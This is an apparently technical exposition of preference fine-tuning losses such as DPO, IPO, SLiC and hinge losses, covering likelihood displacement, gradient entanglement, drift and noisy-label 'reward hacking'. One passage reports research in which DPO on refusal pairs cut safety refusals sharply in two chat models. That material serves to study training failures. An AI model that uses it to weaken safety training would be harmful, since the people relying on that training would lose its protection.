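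Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested the argument on three responses, comparing each pair once. A beat B and C, and B beat C. After 18,000 gradient steps, DPO had moved all probability to A at every strength of regularisation they tried, while IPO kept the probability spread out when regularisation was strong. The policy had only three parameters, so the result confirms the mathematics but does not show how fast a language model would change in the same way.

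DPO's loss is minimised when a response that has lost every comparison it appears in has zero probability. Such responses are common because a prompt has an enormous number of possible answers, and most of the sampled ones appear in the dataset only once.

RLHF can have the same problem in principle. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that in practice developers regularise the reward model, so it underfits the labels and assigns finite reward gaps. With a gap of 3 and $\beta = 1$, the best policy in the two-response example gives the winner a probability of 95%. DPO lacks this accidental protection because it has no reward model.

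### Responses that nobody compared

A finite target margin does not keep the whole policy close to the reference model either. Suppose there is also a third response that appears in no comparison, and the reference model gives each of the three a probability of one third. With $\beta = 1$, IPO's loss is zero whenever the winner is $e \approx 2.72$ times as likely as the loser. The policies (0.73, 0.27, 0) and (0.073, 0.027, 0.90) both meet this condition, although the second gives the third response 90% of the time. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) likewise argues that both losses control the ratio between two responses but not how far each response's probability moves from the reference model.

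In their 2024 study of over-optimisation, Rafailov and colleagues state this in general form. The vector $v$ lists the log ratio $\rho$ for every possible combination of prompt and response. Each preference pair is a row of numbers with +1 at the winner's position, −1 at the loser's and 0 everywhere else. Stacking the rows gives a matrix $Q$, and the implicit margins of all pairs are $\beta Q v$.

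The loss depends on $v$ only through $Qv$, so adding any $u$ with $Qu = 0$ to $v$ leaves every margin and the loss unchanged. These changes form the null space of $Q$, which is vast because $Q$ has one row for each comparison but one column for each possible response to each prompt. For example, if a winner and its loser appear in no other pair, lowering both log ratios by the same amount leaves their margin and the loss unchanged. Both responses become less likely, and since probabilities must sum to one, other responses to that prompt must become more likely.

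The smallest example from Rafailov and colleagues has three responses and two labels that contradict each other about which of the first two is better. The contradiction makes the best margin between those two zero instead of infinite. If the reference model gives them equal probability, the policy (0.5, 0.5, 0) minimises the DPO loss, with an average of $\log 2$. A policy as close as one likes to (0, 0, 1), such as (0.0001, 0.0001, 0.9998), has the same loss.

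The RLHF objective would distinguish between the two policies because it penalises KL divergence from the reference model. If the reference model gives the three responses probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, the first policy's divergence is 0.1 nats and the second's is 2.3 nats. The second policy would therefore incur a larger penalty for moving to the third response, but the DPO loss uses only the two responses in the dataset.

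In DPO's derivation, the policy that minimises the loss is also the best one under the KL penalty, provided that the comparisons cover every response the reference model can produce. Under the same condition, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that IPO's loss has a single minimum. A real dataset covers only a tiny fraction of the possible responses, so neither guarantee applies.

The null-space argument shows that the loss allows drift towards responses outside the data, but not that training causes it. If every response had its own separate score, an update on one pair would change only the scores of those two responses, and the probability of any other response would change only because probabilities must sum to one. In a neural network, responses share weights, so an update on one pair can also raise the scores of other responses.

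Rafailov and colleagues studied this drift in a toy task. A model built a path through a tree by choosing one of three branches at each step, much as a language model builds a response token by token. The dataset contained one preference between two paths. They first trained a small recurrent network to produce the preferred path, as developers often do before preference training, and then applied DPO, IPO or SLiC. Under all three losses, both paths in the pair lost probability, while some paths outside the dataset gained a substantial amount. Contradictory labels cannot explain this outcome, because there was only one label.

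### How lowering the loser can lower the winner

The shared weights also explain why the winner itself can become less likely. Let $g_w$ be the gradient of the winner's log-probability with respect to the network's weights, and $g_l$ the gradient of the loser's. A DPO update moves the weights in the direction $g_w - g_l$. For a small step, *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* derives the following changes:

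$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \approx C\left(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\right), \qquad \Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \approx C\left(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2\right).$$

Here $C$ is the learning rate times $\beta$ times $\sigma(-z)$. The inner product $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ measures how much a step that raises the probability of one response also raises that of the other. The paper calls this coupling gradient entanglement.

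Suppose that $\|g_w\|^2 = 4$, $\|g_l\|^2 = 9$ and the inner product is 5. The winner's log-probability changes by $4 - 5 = -1$ times $C$, and the loser's by $5 - 9 = -4$ times $C$. The margin has grown by $3C$ and the loss has fallen, yet both responses are less likely than before. To first order, the margin never shrinks, and one of three things happens:

| Inner product of the gradients | Winner | Loser |
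|---|---|---|
| below both squared lengths | rises | falls |
| above the winner's squared length, below the loser's | falls | falls further |
| above the loser's squared length, below the winner's | rises further | rises |

Replacing the logistic loss with another function of the same margin changes $C$. If the new loss still decreases as the margin widens, each response moves in the same direction at that step as it would under the logistic loss.

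In DPO runs on a dataset of summaries, the log-probabilities of the winner and loser in held-out pairs rose together for Mistral 7B and fell together for Llama-3 8B. Joint falls are common because the loser's gradient is often larger than the winner's.

Tokens that the two responses share are a main source of entanglement. Suppose the winner is "Positive sentiment", the loser is "Negative sentiment", and the policy gives "sentiment" a probability of 0.9 after "Positive" and 0.6 after "Negative". The gradient with respect to a token's score is one minus its probability, so the winner raises the score of "sentiment" with a strength of 0.1, and the loser lowers it with a strength of 0.4. If the network treats the two contexts as nearly the same, the decrease outweighs the increase, and the winner loses probability on a word that both responses contain.

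An experiment with GPT-2 small, an early language model, followed this pattern. The model labelled the sentiment of short messages, and the losing response always gave the wrong label. When the responses were single words, the winning response became more likely. When both responses continued with the same words, the winning response became less likely, and its probability fell further when the shared ending was longer. In these shared-ending runs, the measured gradients did not meet the equations' condition for the winning response's probability to fall, even though it did. The paper suggests that the small-step approximation is too imprecise to locate the threshold.

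The winner's probability can also fall when the two responses share no tokens. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found large falls when each response was one token and the training data contained one prompt. The models had to say whether they agreed with a statement. After brief training to give the preferred answer, each model went through DPO on a single pair. The table gives the largest fall in the winner's probability, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

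| Model | Winner over loser | Winner's probability | Some of the tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | "yes" and other spellings |

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the probability moves to responses as good as the winner, as in the last row, and catastrophic when it moves to much worse ones, such as responses with the opposite meaning.

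In an invented example, training a language model to prefer "No" over "Never" can make it produce "Yes". The model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and scores each possible next token by the inner product of the hidden state and that token's vector. In this example, the token vectors are (−1, 1) for "No", (−1.5, 1) for "Never" and (1, 0) for "Yes". To widen the margin of "No" over "Never", training moves the hidden state in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector, which is (0.5, 0).

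| Hidden state | Scores of "No", "Never", "Yes" | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 4), before training | 3, 2.5, 1 | 57.4%, 34.8%, 7.8% |
| (3, 4), after training | 1, −0.5, 3 | 11.6%, 2.6%, 85.8% |

The margin between the two trained tokens has grown from 0.5 to 1.5, as intended. But "No" and "Never" have similar vectors, and subtracting one from the other removes most of what they have in common. The direction that remains raises "Yes" more than any other token.

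The example keeps the token vectors fixed and moves only the hidden state. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* analyses the opposite case, where the hidden state is frozen and only the last layer is trained. It proves, under simplifying assumptions, that the probability of the winner in a one-token pair then rises. Razin and colleagues trained whole models, and their results show that the winner's probability does not always rise in that setting.

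For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the hidden states. If $H_w$ is the sum of the hidden states along the winner and $H_l$ the sum along the loser, the score is

$$\langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \|H_w\|^2.$$

A high score predicts that the winner will become less likely during training, as does a large inner product in the equations for gradient entanglement. The researchers ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, by this score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The winners' probability fell furthest in the highest-scoring groups and rose in the lowest-scoring ones, and the groups followed the order of their scores for every model tested. Earlier work had proposed the number of edits between the two responses as a warning sign, but that number did not predict the fall.

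Their most serious result concerns safety training. They used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT on unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench. For each prompt, they drew two responses from the model being trained and preferred refusals to answers that complied. Both models already refused most of the prompts, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. After training, the share of training prompts refused fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Refusals on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts.

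The data did not favour compliance over refusal. Training on only the pairs with two refusals, or only the pairs with two compliant answers, also reduced refusals. In human-labelled pairs drawn from a varied set of other models, the two responses were less alike, and DPO on those pairs made the preferred responses more likely. Keeping only the 5% of the original pairs whose responses were least similar, after adjusting for length, prevented the drop in refusals.

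Image generators show the same pattern. A diffusion model creates a picture by removing noise in steps, and preference training uses the error in its noise predictions in place of log-probabilities. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) observed in *Diffusion-SDPO* that when Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained with DPO, the errors for both winner and loser grew while the margin widened as intended. Their safeguard shrinks the loser's gradient whenever the full gradient would make the winner worse. With the squared lengths of 4 and 9 and inner product of 5 used above, multiplying the loser's gradient by $4/5$ would hold the winner steady to first order and still lower the loser. Computing the exact factor would take a lot of computation, so the method estimates it from gradients at the model's output and adds a safety allowance.

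### When a fall in likelihood accompanies improvement

A falling winner is not always a sign of damage. Rafailov and colleagues point out that developers usually train the reference model on the preferred responses before DPO begins. The winners then resemble responses that the reference model would generate itself, and their average log ratio is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big).$$

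A KL divergence cannot be negative, so this average starts at zero and cannot rise above it. Any policy that differs from the reference model, for better or worse, will on average make such winners less likely. Rafailov and colleagues compared the winners' likelihood with the win rates of their summarisation models. As the likelihood fell, the win rate first rose and later declined. They conclude that some fall in likelihood is necessary for improvement under the usual training procedure.

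This fits the refusal experiment. The winners there came from the starting model, so a modest fall in their average likelihood would have been normal. The harm came from the responses that gained probability, and the average does not show which ones they were. Razin and colleagues infer from DPO's success in general instruction-following that displacement is often benign there. A developer who watches only the winners' likelihood could therefore stop a useful run too early or miss a harmful one. Evaluating the policy's current responses gives more direct evidence.

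### Chance labels and rare responses

Fine-tuning can do harm even when the model does not drift far. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) attributes this harm to sparse data. A response that appears in few comparisons can, by chance, look much better or worse than it is.

One failure, called Type I reward hacking, starts when a poor response wins a comparison by luck. Suppose response A is good and appears in many comparisons with B, while C is poor and appears only once, against A. If A's true reward exceeds C's by 1, the Bradley-Terry model gives C a 27% chance of winning. If C wins, the many comparisons between A and B provide no evidence against the mistaken label, so training raises C relative to A.

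Rashidinejad and Tian prove that DPO, IPO and SimPO can all fail in this way at every value of their regularisation coefficients. Their example has three responses, with true rewards between 0 and 1. With probability at least about 10%, the trained policy's average reward is more than 0.15 below that of the best available policy.

In this construction, no allowed policy can make one response more than $e \approx 2.72$ times as likely as another. If the reference model gives all three responses equal probability, every allowed policy is within about 0.12 nats of it. The construction involves neither an infinite margin nor a large KL divergence. A penalty on distance from the reference model cannot single out the unreliable label.

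In the opposite failure, Type II reward hacking, a good response loses a comparison by chance. The starting model may already be the best policy available and give that response a high probability, but one unlucky label leads training to lower that probability. Rashidinejad and Tian construct a case in which the average reward falls by more than 0.1, again with a probability of at least about 10%. Adding a term that directly raises the winners' likelihood does not prevent this failure, because the good response is recorded as a loser.

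The remedy has a separate part for each type. For Type I, a method called POWER trains the policy against the least favourable reward function that still fits the comparisons reasonably well. Its practical loss compares average log-probabilities per token, as SimPO does, and adds a term that raises the winners' likelihood. With enough weight on this term, POWER finds the best policy in the Type I example, but in the Type II example it still ends more than 0.2 below the best.

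The second part, dynamic labels, treats each preference label as a number that can change during training. At every step, the label moves slightly towards the value at which the current policy would receive no update. If a comparison is rare, the label reaches that value before the policy has moved far, so the policy stays close to its starting preference. If a comparison is frequent, the policy learns the observed preference before the label reaches that value. Unlike skipping satisfied pairs, this method can stop updating the policy on a pair even when the policy does not favour the recorded winner.

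The full method did well on benchmarks with Llama-3-8B models. Trained on about 7,000 existing pairs, DPO reached a length-corrected win rate of 18.5% on AlpacaEval 2. POWER reached 29.6%, and dynamic labels raised this to 31.5%. SimPO, which has neither of the two safeguards, reached 25.4%, so using log-probabilities per token may account for much of the improvement over DPO. In a larger set-up, with responses sampled from the starting model, DPO reached 44.2%, POWER 46.9% and the full method 49.0%. Dynamic labels added about 2 points in both set-ups. The benchmarks cannot confirm that this gain came from resisting chance labels, because they do not identify which labels were wrong.

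## How a hinge loss skips a pair that is already satisfied

A hinge loss falls to zero once a preference pair's margin reaches a set target, and the pair then contributes nothing to the update. DPO's logistic loss has no finite target when no labels in the data contradict the pair's label, so it always favours a larger margin. Skipping satisfied pairs removes one cause of drift, but the model can still drift because pairs share weights and the data doesn't cover every response.

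### The gradient and the training step

The hinge loss for one pair is

$$L = \max(0,\; 1 - z),$$

where $z = \beta\,(\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l))$ is the implicit margin relative to the reference model, as before. The target margin is 1. Below it, the loss falls by one unit for every unit of margin gained, and above it the loss is constant. The reference model is frozen, so $z$ depends on the weights only through the policy's two log-probabilities. The chain rule then gives

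$$\nabla_\theta L = \begin{cases} -\beta\,(g_w - g_l) & \text{if } z < 1, \\ 0 & \text{if } z > 1, \end{cases}$$

where $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the winner's and the loser's log-probability. At $z = 1$ the loss has a corner and no single slope. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that the theory of subgradients justifies using zero there, so a pair exactly on target counts as satisfied.

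The logistic loss weights the direction $g_w - g_l$ by $\sigma(-z)$, and IPO's squared loss weights the same direction by $2(1-z)$.

| Implicit margin $z$ | Logistic weight | Hinge weight | Squared weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0 | −4 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0 | −8 |

A negative weight reverses the update, so the squared loss pulls a margin of 3 or 5 back down to 1, while the hinge leaves it unchanged. Below the target, the hinge weight stays at 1 instead of shrinking as the margin grows, so the hinge pushes harder than DPO does. The pair worked through earlier, with $z = 0.8$, has a hinge weight of 1 and a logistic weight of 0.31.

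In pseudocode, one training step looks like this:

```
total = 0
for each pair (x, winner, loser) in the batch:
    rho_w = log policy(winner | x) - log reference(winner | x)
    rho_l = log policy(loser | x)  - log reference(loser | x)
    z = beta * (rho_w - rho_l)
    if z < 1:
        total = total + (1 - z)
    # otherwise skip: the pair adds nothing
update the policy's weights to reduce total / batch_size
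```

The policy still has to run a forward pass on a skipped pair to compute its margin, so skipping can save only the backward pass, which computes the gradient.

Skipping half of a batch does not necessarily halve the change in the weights. Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides the gradient by a running measure of its recent size. Wu and colleagues point out that this cancels a constant factor such as $\beta$. For the same reason, if training regularly skips half of each batch, Adam largely restores the size of the step, and the remaining pairs determine its direction. Adam also averages over recent gradients, so a pair can keep influencing the weights for a few steps after it reaches the target.

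### Pairs with divided labels

The hinge does not always stop earlier than DPO. Suppose several annotators label the same pair and a share $p$ of them choose one response. Every vote for the other response counts as a pair with margin $-z$. If the policy can adjust this margin freely, each loss has its minimum at a different place:

| Share choosing the favoured response | Logistic | Hinge | Squared |
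|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | anywhere from −1 to 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 100% | no finite minimum | 1 or more | 1 |

When 60% of a pair's labels favour one response, the hinge loss raises the margin to its target, more than twice the margin the logistic loss would reach. Until the margin reaches that target, the majority's labels push it up more strongly than the minority's push it down, so a narrow majority produces the same margin as a nearly unanimous one. The logistic loss settles at the margin that reproduces the observed share of labels. Compared with the logistic loss, the hinge therefore limits the margin most when the labels agree, as is always the case for a pair with only one label.

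### Finite and unbounded solutions

For a linear model, the argument that stopping updates on satisfied pairs bounds drift is exact. Each pair has a vector $v$, the winner's features minus the loser's, and a margin $z = w \cdot v$, where $w$ holds the trainable weights. Every margin is zero at $w = 0$, as it is when the policy equals the reference model, so the length of $w$ corresponds to drift. The data are separable if some $w$ gives every pair a positive margin.

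*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that on separable data the logistic loss has no minimum at any finite weight vector $w$. If $w^*$ ranks all the pairs correctly, moving $w$ a short way in the direction of $w^*$ raises every margin. A higher margin always lowers the logistic loss, so the gradient cannot be zero at any finite $w$. Gradient descent with a small enough step therefore drives the loss towards zero while the length of $w$ and every margin grow without limit.

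A hinge loss on the same data reaches zero at a finite $w$. Let the separation $s$ be the smallest margin in the dataset when $w$ has length 1 and points in the best direction. Margins are proportional to the length of $w$, so a vector of length $1/s$ in that direction gives every pair a margin of at least 1. If $s = 0.1$, a length of 10 is enough. *Online Learning* (2019) uses the same relation, in which the length of the shortest zero-loss vector is inversely proportional to the separation.

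Under the logistic loss, $w$ grows slowly, as in the earlier two-response example. Soudry and colleagues show that it eventually grows like the shortest zero-loss vector multiplied by $\log t$, where $t$ is the number of steps. With $s = 0.1$, this leading term is about 69 long after 1,000 steps and 138 after a million.

Some solutions of the hinge loss lie far from the starting point. If $w$ satisfies every pair, so does $100w$, and the hinge loss is zero for both. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* warns that a margin requirement means little unless something penalises large weights. Support vector machines, which are classifiers that use the hinge loss, add such a penalty. Without one, the training procedure limits drift by starting at $w = 0$ and stopping soon after the loss reaches zero.

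Stopping there also has a drawback in ordinary classification. Soudry and colleagues show that as the weights grow under the logistic loss, their direction slowly approaches the direction with the largest separation. This can improve a classifier long after it has made its last training error, even while its loss on held-out data rises. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also describes late training as the weights growing in length while their direction slowly turns. Lizama (2020), in *Implicitly Maximizing Margins with the Hinge Loss*, regarded the early halt as a defect and removed it by raising the target each time all examples had met it. On a standard set of handwritten digits, this loss had a test error of 1.39%, compared with 1.80% for cross-entropy (the many-class form of the logistic loss) and 1.50% for cross-entropy with normalised gradients.

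That result does not carry over directly to preference fine-tuning. A classifier's decisions depend only on the sign of its output, so doubling $w$ changes none of them. What a policy generates also depends on the size of its log ratios. Doubling them squares the factor by which training has changed the winner's odds against the loser, which can substantially change the generated text.

### The perceptron and passive-aggressive learning

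Updating only on examples that fall short is much older than language models. In 1957, Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, a linear classifier that learns one example at a time. In the version with a margin, training adds $v$ to $w$ if $z < 1$ and leaves $w$ unchanged otherwise.

Novikoff published a proof in 1962 that bounds the number of updates on separable data, and *Patterns, predictions, and actions* adapts the proof to the version with a margin. Let $R$ be the length of the longest $v$.

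1. An update changes the squared length of $w$ by $2z + \|v\|^2$. Updates happen only when $z < 1$, so the increase is at most $2 + R^2$.
2. Each update also moves $w$ by at least $s$ along the best direction.
3. After $m$ updates, the length of $w$ is therefore at least $ms$ and at most $\sqrt{m(2 + R^2)}$.
4. Both can hold only if $m \le (2 + R^2)/s^2$, which also keeps the length of $w$ at or below $(2 + R^2)/s$.

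With $R = 1$ and $s = 0.1$, the perceptron makes at most 300 updates and $w$ never becomes longer than 30. These limits are the same for a thousand pairs as for a million, provided the separation is the same. Once every pair is satisfied, further passes over the data do not change $w$.

The same reasoning shows that skipping satisfied pairs gives some protection against overfitting. If training never updates on an example, removing that example leaves the final model unchanged. Vapnik and Chervonenkis used this to bound errors on new examples. Under their assumptions, a perceptron trained until it satisfies all $n$ examples misses the margin on a new one with probability at most $(2 + R^2)/(s^2(n + 1))$, averaged over possible datasets. With the values above and 60,000 pairs, this bound is 0.5%. It applies only to new examples from the same source as the training data, so it covers overfitting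 but not over-optimisation.

The perceptron always adds the whole of $v$, which can carry a pair far beyond its target. Crammer, Dekel and colleagues (2006), in *Online Passive-Aggressive Algorithms*, replaced this with the smallest change to $w$ that brings the current example to a margin of 1. If the example already meets the margin, the algorithm is passive and does nothing. Otherwise, the new weights are

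$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{1 - z}{\|v\|^2}\, v.$$

For example, take $w = (0.1, 0)$ and $v = (3, 4)$. The margin is 0.3 and the squared length of $v$ is 25, so the update adds $0.7/25 = 0.028$ times $v$. This gives $w = (0.184, 0.112)$ and a margin of exactly 1. A perceptron update would have produced a margin of 25.3.

Crammer and colleagues' proof for separable data also implies a limit on drift. No update increases the distance between $w$ and any vector that satisfies all the pairs. Since $w$ starts at zero, it is never more than twice as long as the shortest such vector, which is 20 in the running example.

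Crammer and colleagues' method is vulnerable to wrong labels because it changes the weights as much as needed to meet each example's margin. One mislabelled example can cause several later mistakes. They therefore offer variants that limit or soften the step and may leave an example short of its margin. Wrong or conflicting labels also weaken the older bound on mistakes. When no weight vector satisfies every example, that bound grows with the number of training examples instead of staying fixed, as *Multiclass Linear Perceptrons with Multiplicative Margins* (2026) notes.

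All these guarantees apply to linear models, including kernel methods, which are linear in a fixed set of transformed features. The proofs depend on $v$ staying the same while $w$ changes. Fine-tuning a language model changes the features, so the separation $s$ is not a fixed property of the data, and the number of updates has no comparable limit. The linear results explain why a hinge might bound drift in a language model, but do not prove it will.

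### How far a satisfied pair may have moved

A hinge loss can allow a very large change even when every pair stops exactly at its target. By DPO's derivation, a margin of 1 means that training has multiplied the winner's odds against the loser by $e^{1/\beta}$. If the two responses start equally likely, the hinge stops at odds of 2.7 to 1 when $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 to 1 when $\beta = 0.1$.

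The target sets how much the odds change, so the final odds depend on where they started. In the invented example from the beginning, the reference model gave the winner a log-probability of −60 and the loser −50. With $\beta = 0.1$, the pair reaches its target when the gap has moved by 10 nats in the winner's favour, which makes the two responses equally likely. If they had started out equally likely, the same change would have made the winner about 22,000 times as likely as the loser.

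Ten nats is also a small change per token when it is spread over a long response. Suppose both responses have 200 tokens, and the winner gains 5 nats while the loser loses 5. Each of the winner's tokens gains 0.025 nats on average, which multiplies its probability by about 1.025, so a token at 50% would rise to about 51.3%. The odds of whole responses change much more because the per-token factors multiply together.

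For short responses, the same target allows a much more abrupt change. If the two responses differ only in one final token, such as "yes" or "no", all 10 nats must come from that choice, which moves from even odds to 22,000 to 1. The change in wording that a target on total log-probability allows therefore depends on how long the responses are and how much they have in common.

### From RRHF to a hinge with a reference model

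The first hinge-like losses for preference fine-tuning had no reference model, and they did not fully stop training on satisfied pairs. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, wanted a method simpler than PPO. They gathered several responses to each prompt from the model itself, other models and existing datasets, and ranked them with a reward model. The policy's own score for response $i$ is $p_i$, its average log-probability per token. If $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, the ranking loss is

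$$\sum_{r_i < r_j} \max(0,\; p_i - p_j).$$

A comparison adds to the loss only while the policy gives the worse response the higher score. The target margin is zero, so any lead for the better response is enough. Earlier work on summarisation used a larger margin for responses further apart in the ranking. Yuan and colleagues left this larger margin out because they had good results without it and tuning it took time.

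RRHF adds a second loss, the negative log-probability of the response with the highest reward. This loss has no threshold, so even when the policy ranks all the responses correctly and RRHF skips every comparison, training on that prompt still makes the best response more likely. The two losses have equal weight. Giving the ranking loss 10 or 100 times as much weight led to worse results in preliminary tests.

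A margin above zero came with SLiC-HF, which adapted sequence likelihood calibration to human preferences. The original version had ranked a model's outputs by their similarity to a reference text. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, ranked them by human preference instead and minimised

$$\max\big(0,\; \delta - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) \;-\; \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{ref}} \mid x).$$

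A pair satisfies the hinge once the winner's total log-probability exceeds the loser's by $\delta$. With $\delta = 1$, the value used in the paper, the winner must be about 2.7 times as likely as the loser. The last term raises the likelihood of a target response $y_{\text{ref}}$, with strength $\lambda$. It is meant to keep the policy near its starting point, much as a KL penalty would, but without a second copy of the model in memory. The target can be the response from the earlier supervised training data or the best-ranked of several samples from the starting model, and the choice made little difference.

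The likelihood term remains active after the hinge reaches zero, so SLiC-HF does not fully skip a satisfied pair either. The term protects the winner only indirectly, because it raises the likelihood of $y_{\text{ref}}$, which may be a different text, and the winner can still become less likely. Wu and colleagues write the SLiC-HF loss with the winner in place of $y_{\text{ref}}$. That version would oppose likelihood displacement directly, but it is not the original formula.

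Zhao and colleagues also found an early sign that a hinge is not enough to stop drift. When they trained directly on human comparisons of other models' summaries, the hinge part of the loss fell as expected, but the policy's summaries kept getting longer without levelling off. Training on ranked samples from the starting model converged reliably. They suspected that the human comparisons contained too many texts unlike the policy's own. Raw log-probabilities may also have contributed, because a long winner tends to have a low total, so it stays below the target for longer and receives more updates than a short one. But they cannot be the whole explanation, because training on the starting model's samples used raw totals too.

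Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, treated DPO and SLiC as classifiers that predict which response wins. DPO is then a logistic regression, and SLiC is almost a support vector machine, except that it compares raw log-probabilities where DPO compares ratios to the reference model. They therefore divided each of SLiC's probabilities by the reference model's, which gives the hinge loss at the start of this section, $\max(0,\; 1 - z)$.

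Liu and colleagues write the coefficient in $z$ as $\gamma$, because they use $\beta$ for a setting that controls which sampled responses to keep. They also drop the likelihood term, since it did not significantly improve their results. Without that term, a satisfied pair has a gradient of exactly zero. Later comparisons, including the one by Rafailov and colleagues, use this form of the hinge under the name SLiC.

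With their default coefficient of 0.05, the target is $1/0.05 = 20$ nats, compared with 1 nat in SLiC-HF, even though the losses share a name. Under the 20-nat target, two responses that start equally likely would reach odds of about 485 million to 1 before training on the pair stopped.

Consider an untrained pair in which the winner has 20 tokens and a total log-probability of −40, and the loser has 40 tokens and a total of −60. The three methods treat it differently:

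| Method | What the hinge compares | Target | This pair before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF | average log-probability per token | 0 | −2.0 against −1.5: trains |
| SLiC-HF | total log-probability | 1 nat | winner ahead by 20 nats: hinge skips |
| Liu and colleagues | change in total log-probability since the start | 20 nats | no change yet: trains |

SLiC-HF counts the pair as satisfied mainly because the winner is short. The hinge loss with a reference model trains on the pair until the winner's lead grows from 20 nats to 40.

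### What can happen to a pair after training skips it

A hinge does limit how far a pair's own updates can lower its winner's log-probability. In the earlier example of gradient entanglement, the winner's log-probability fell by 1 unit and the loser's by 4 for every 3 units that the gap between them widened. If those proportions stayed fixed, widening the gap by the 10 nats that the hinge requires at $\beta = 0.1$ would lower the winner's log-probability by 3.3 nats, making the winner 28 times less likely. DPO would keep widening the gap, and by $z = 3$ the winner's log-probability would have fallen by 10 nats.

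After the pair reaches its target, updates on other pairs can still move it. If training takes a small step on another pair, whose gradients are $g'_w$ and $g'_l$, the skipped winner's log-probability changes by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \approx \eta\beta\,\langle g_w,\; g'_w - g'_l\rangle,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Nothing in the hinge loss makes this inner product zero or positive, and the same holds for the loser.

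A satisfied pair's margin can fall back below the target when the model updates on another pair. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* points out that a perceptron update on one example can introduce errors on others. In a linear model with $w = (1, 0)$, a pair with $v = (1, 0)$ has a margin of 1 and is satisfied. A second pair with $v = (-0.5, 1)$ has a margin of −0.5. A passive-aggressive update that raises the second pair's margin to 1 changes $w$ to $(0.4, 1.2)$, and the first pair's margin drops to 0.4. The hinge loss handles this well because the first pair becomes active again at full weight.

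The hinge loss does not correct a fall in likelihood that both responses share. In the earlier pair, the reference log-probabilities are −60 for the winner and −50 for the loser. If the policy has moved both to −55 and $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is exactly 1 and training skips the pair. If updates on other pairs then lower both responses by 12 nats, to −67, the margin stays at 1 and the loss stays at zero. The winner is now about 1,100 times less likely than under the reference model, but the pair produces no update to raise its likelihood again.

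The margin can also keep growing after the pair stops contributing. If many winners in the dataset share a trait, such as a polite tone, training on the pairs that still fall short makes that trait more likely everywhere. If a pair with a polite winner is skipped at a margin of 1, its margin can still grow to 3 or 5 without another update from that pair. The squared loss would pull the margin back down, but the hinge loss sets only a minimum for each pair.

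## Choosing the margin at which a pair is skipped

The target margin affects the result more than the use of a hinge loss does. In one comparison on Llama 3 8B, two hinge losses that differed mainly in how they measured the margin and how large a margin they required scored 24 percentage points apart on AlpacaEval 2. Among fixed targets, moderate ones have worked best in published tests. Several methods instead set a separate target for each pair. Some of them give a larger target to pairs that the model already ranks well, while others give those pairs a smaller one.

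### RePO's margin

For RePO, Wu and colleagues took over SimPO's reference-free margin. With $a_w$ and $a_l$ for the winner's and the loser's average log-probability per token, it is

$$\Delta = a_w - a_l.$$

The loss is a hinge, $\max(0,\, m - \Delta)$, whose only setting is the target margin $m$. At $m = 0.4$, training skips a pair once the geometric mean probability of the winner's tokens is about 1.5 times that of the loser's.

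Even a target of 0.4 adds up over a long response. The table converts several targets to the same unit, for two 200-token responses that start out equally likely.

| Method and setting | Gap in total log-probability at the target |
|---|---|
| SLiC-HF, target of 1 nat | 1 nat |
| Hinge with a reference model, $\beta = 0.1$ | 10 nats |
| SimPO, $\beta = 10$, $\gamma = 3$ | 60 nats |
| RePO, $m = 0.4$ | 80 nats |

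Shared wording makes a per-token target harder to reach. If the two responses have 180 tokens in common and those tokens are equally probable in both, the other 20 must supply all 80 nats, an average of 4 nats each, which is a factor of about 55 in probability. *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument for using smaller targets on pairs that share much of their wording.

### SimPO's soft margin and the hidden filter in beta

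SimPO sets a target margin $m$ but has no cutoff beyond which pairs are skipped. Its loss is $-\log \sigma(\beta(\Delta - m))$, where $m$ is SimPO's margin setting $\gamma$ divided by $\beta$. Up to a constant factor, the weight on a pair's gradient is $\sigma(\beta(m - \Delta))$. This weight declines gradually towards zero as $\Delta$ grows, and is one half at the target, halfway through the decline. The table shows the decline for $m = 0.4$.

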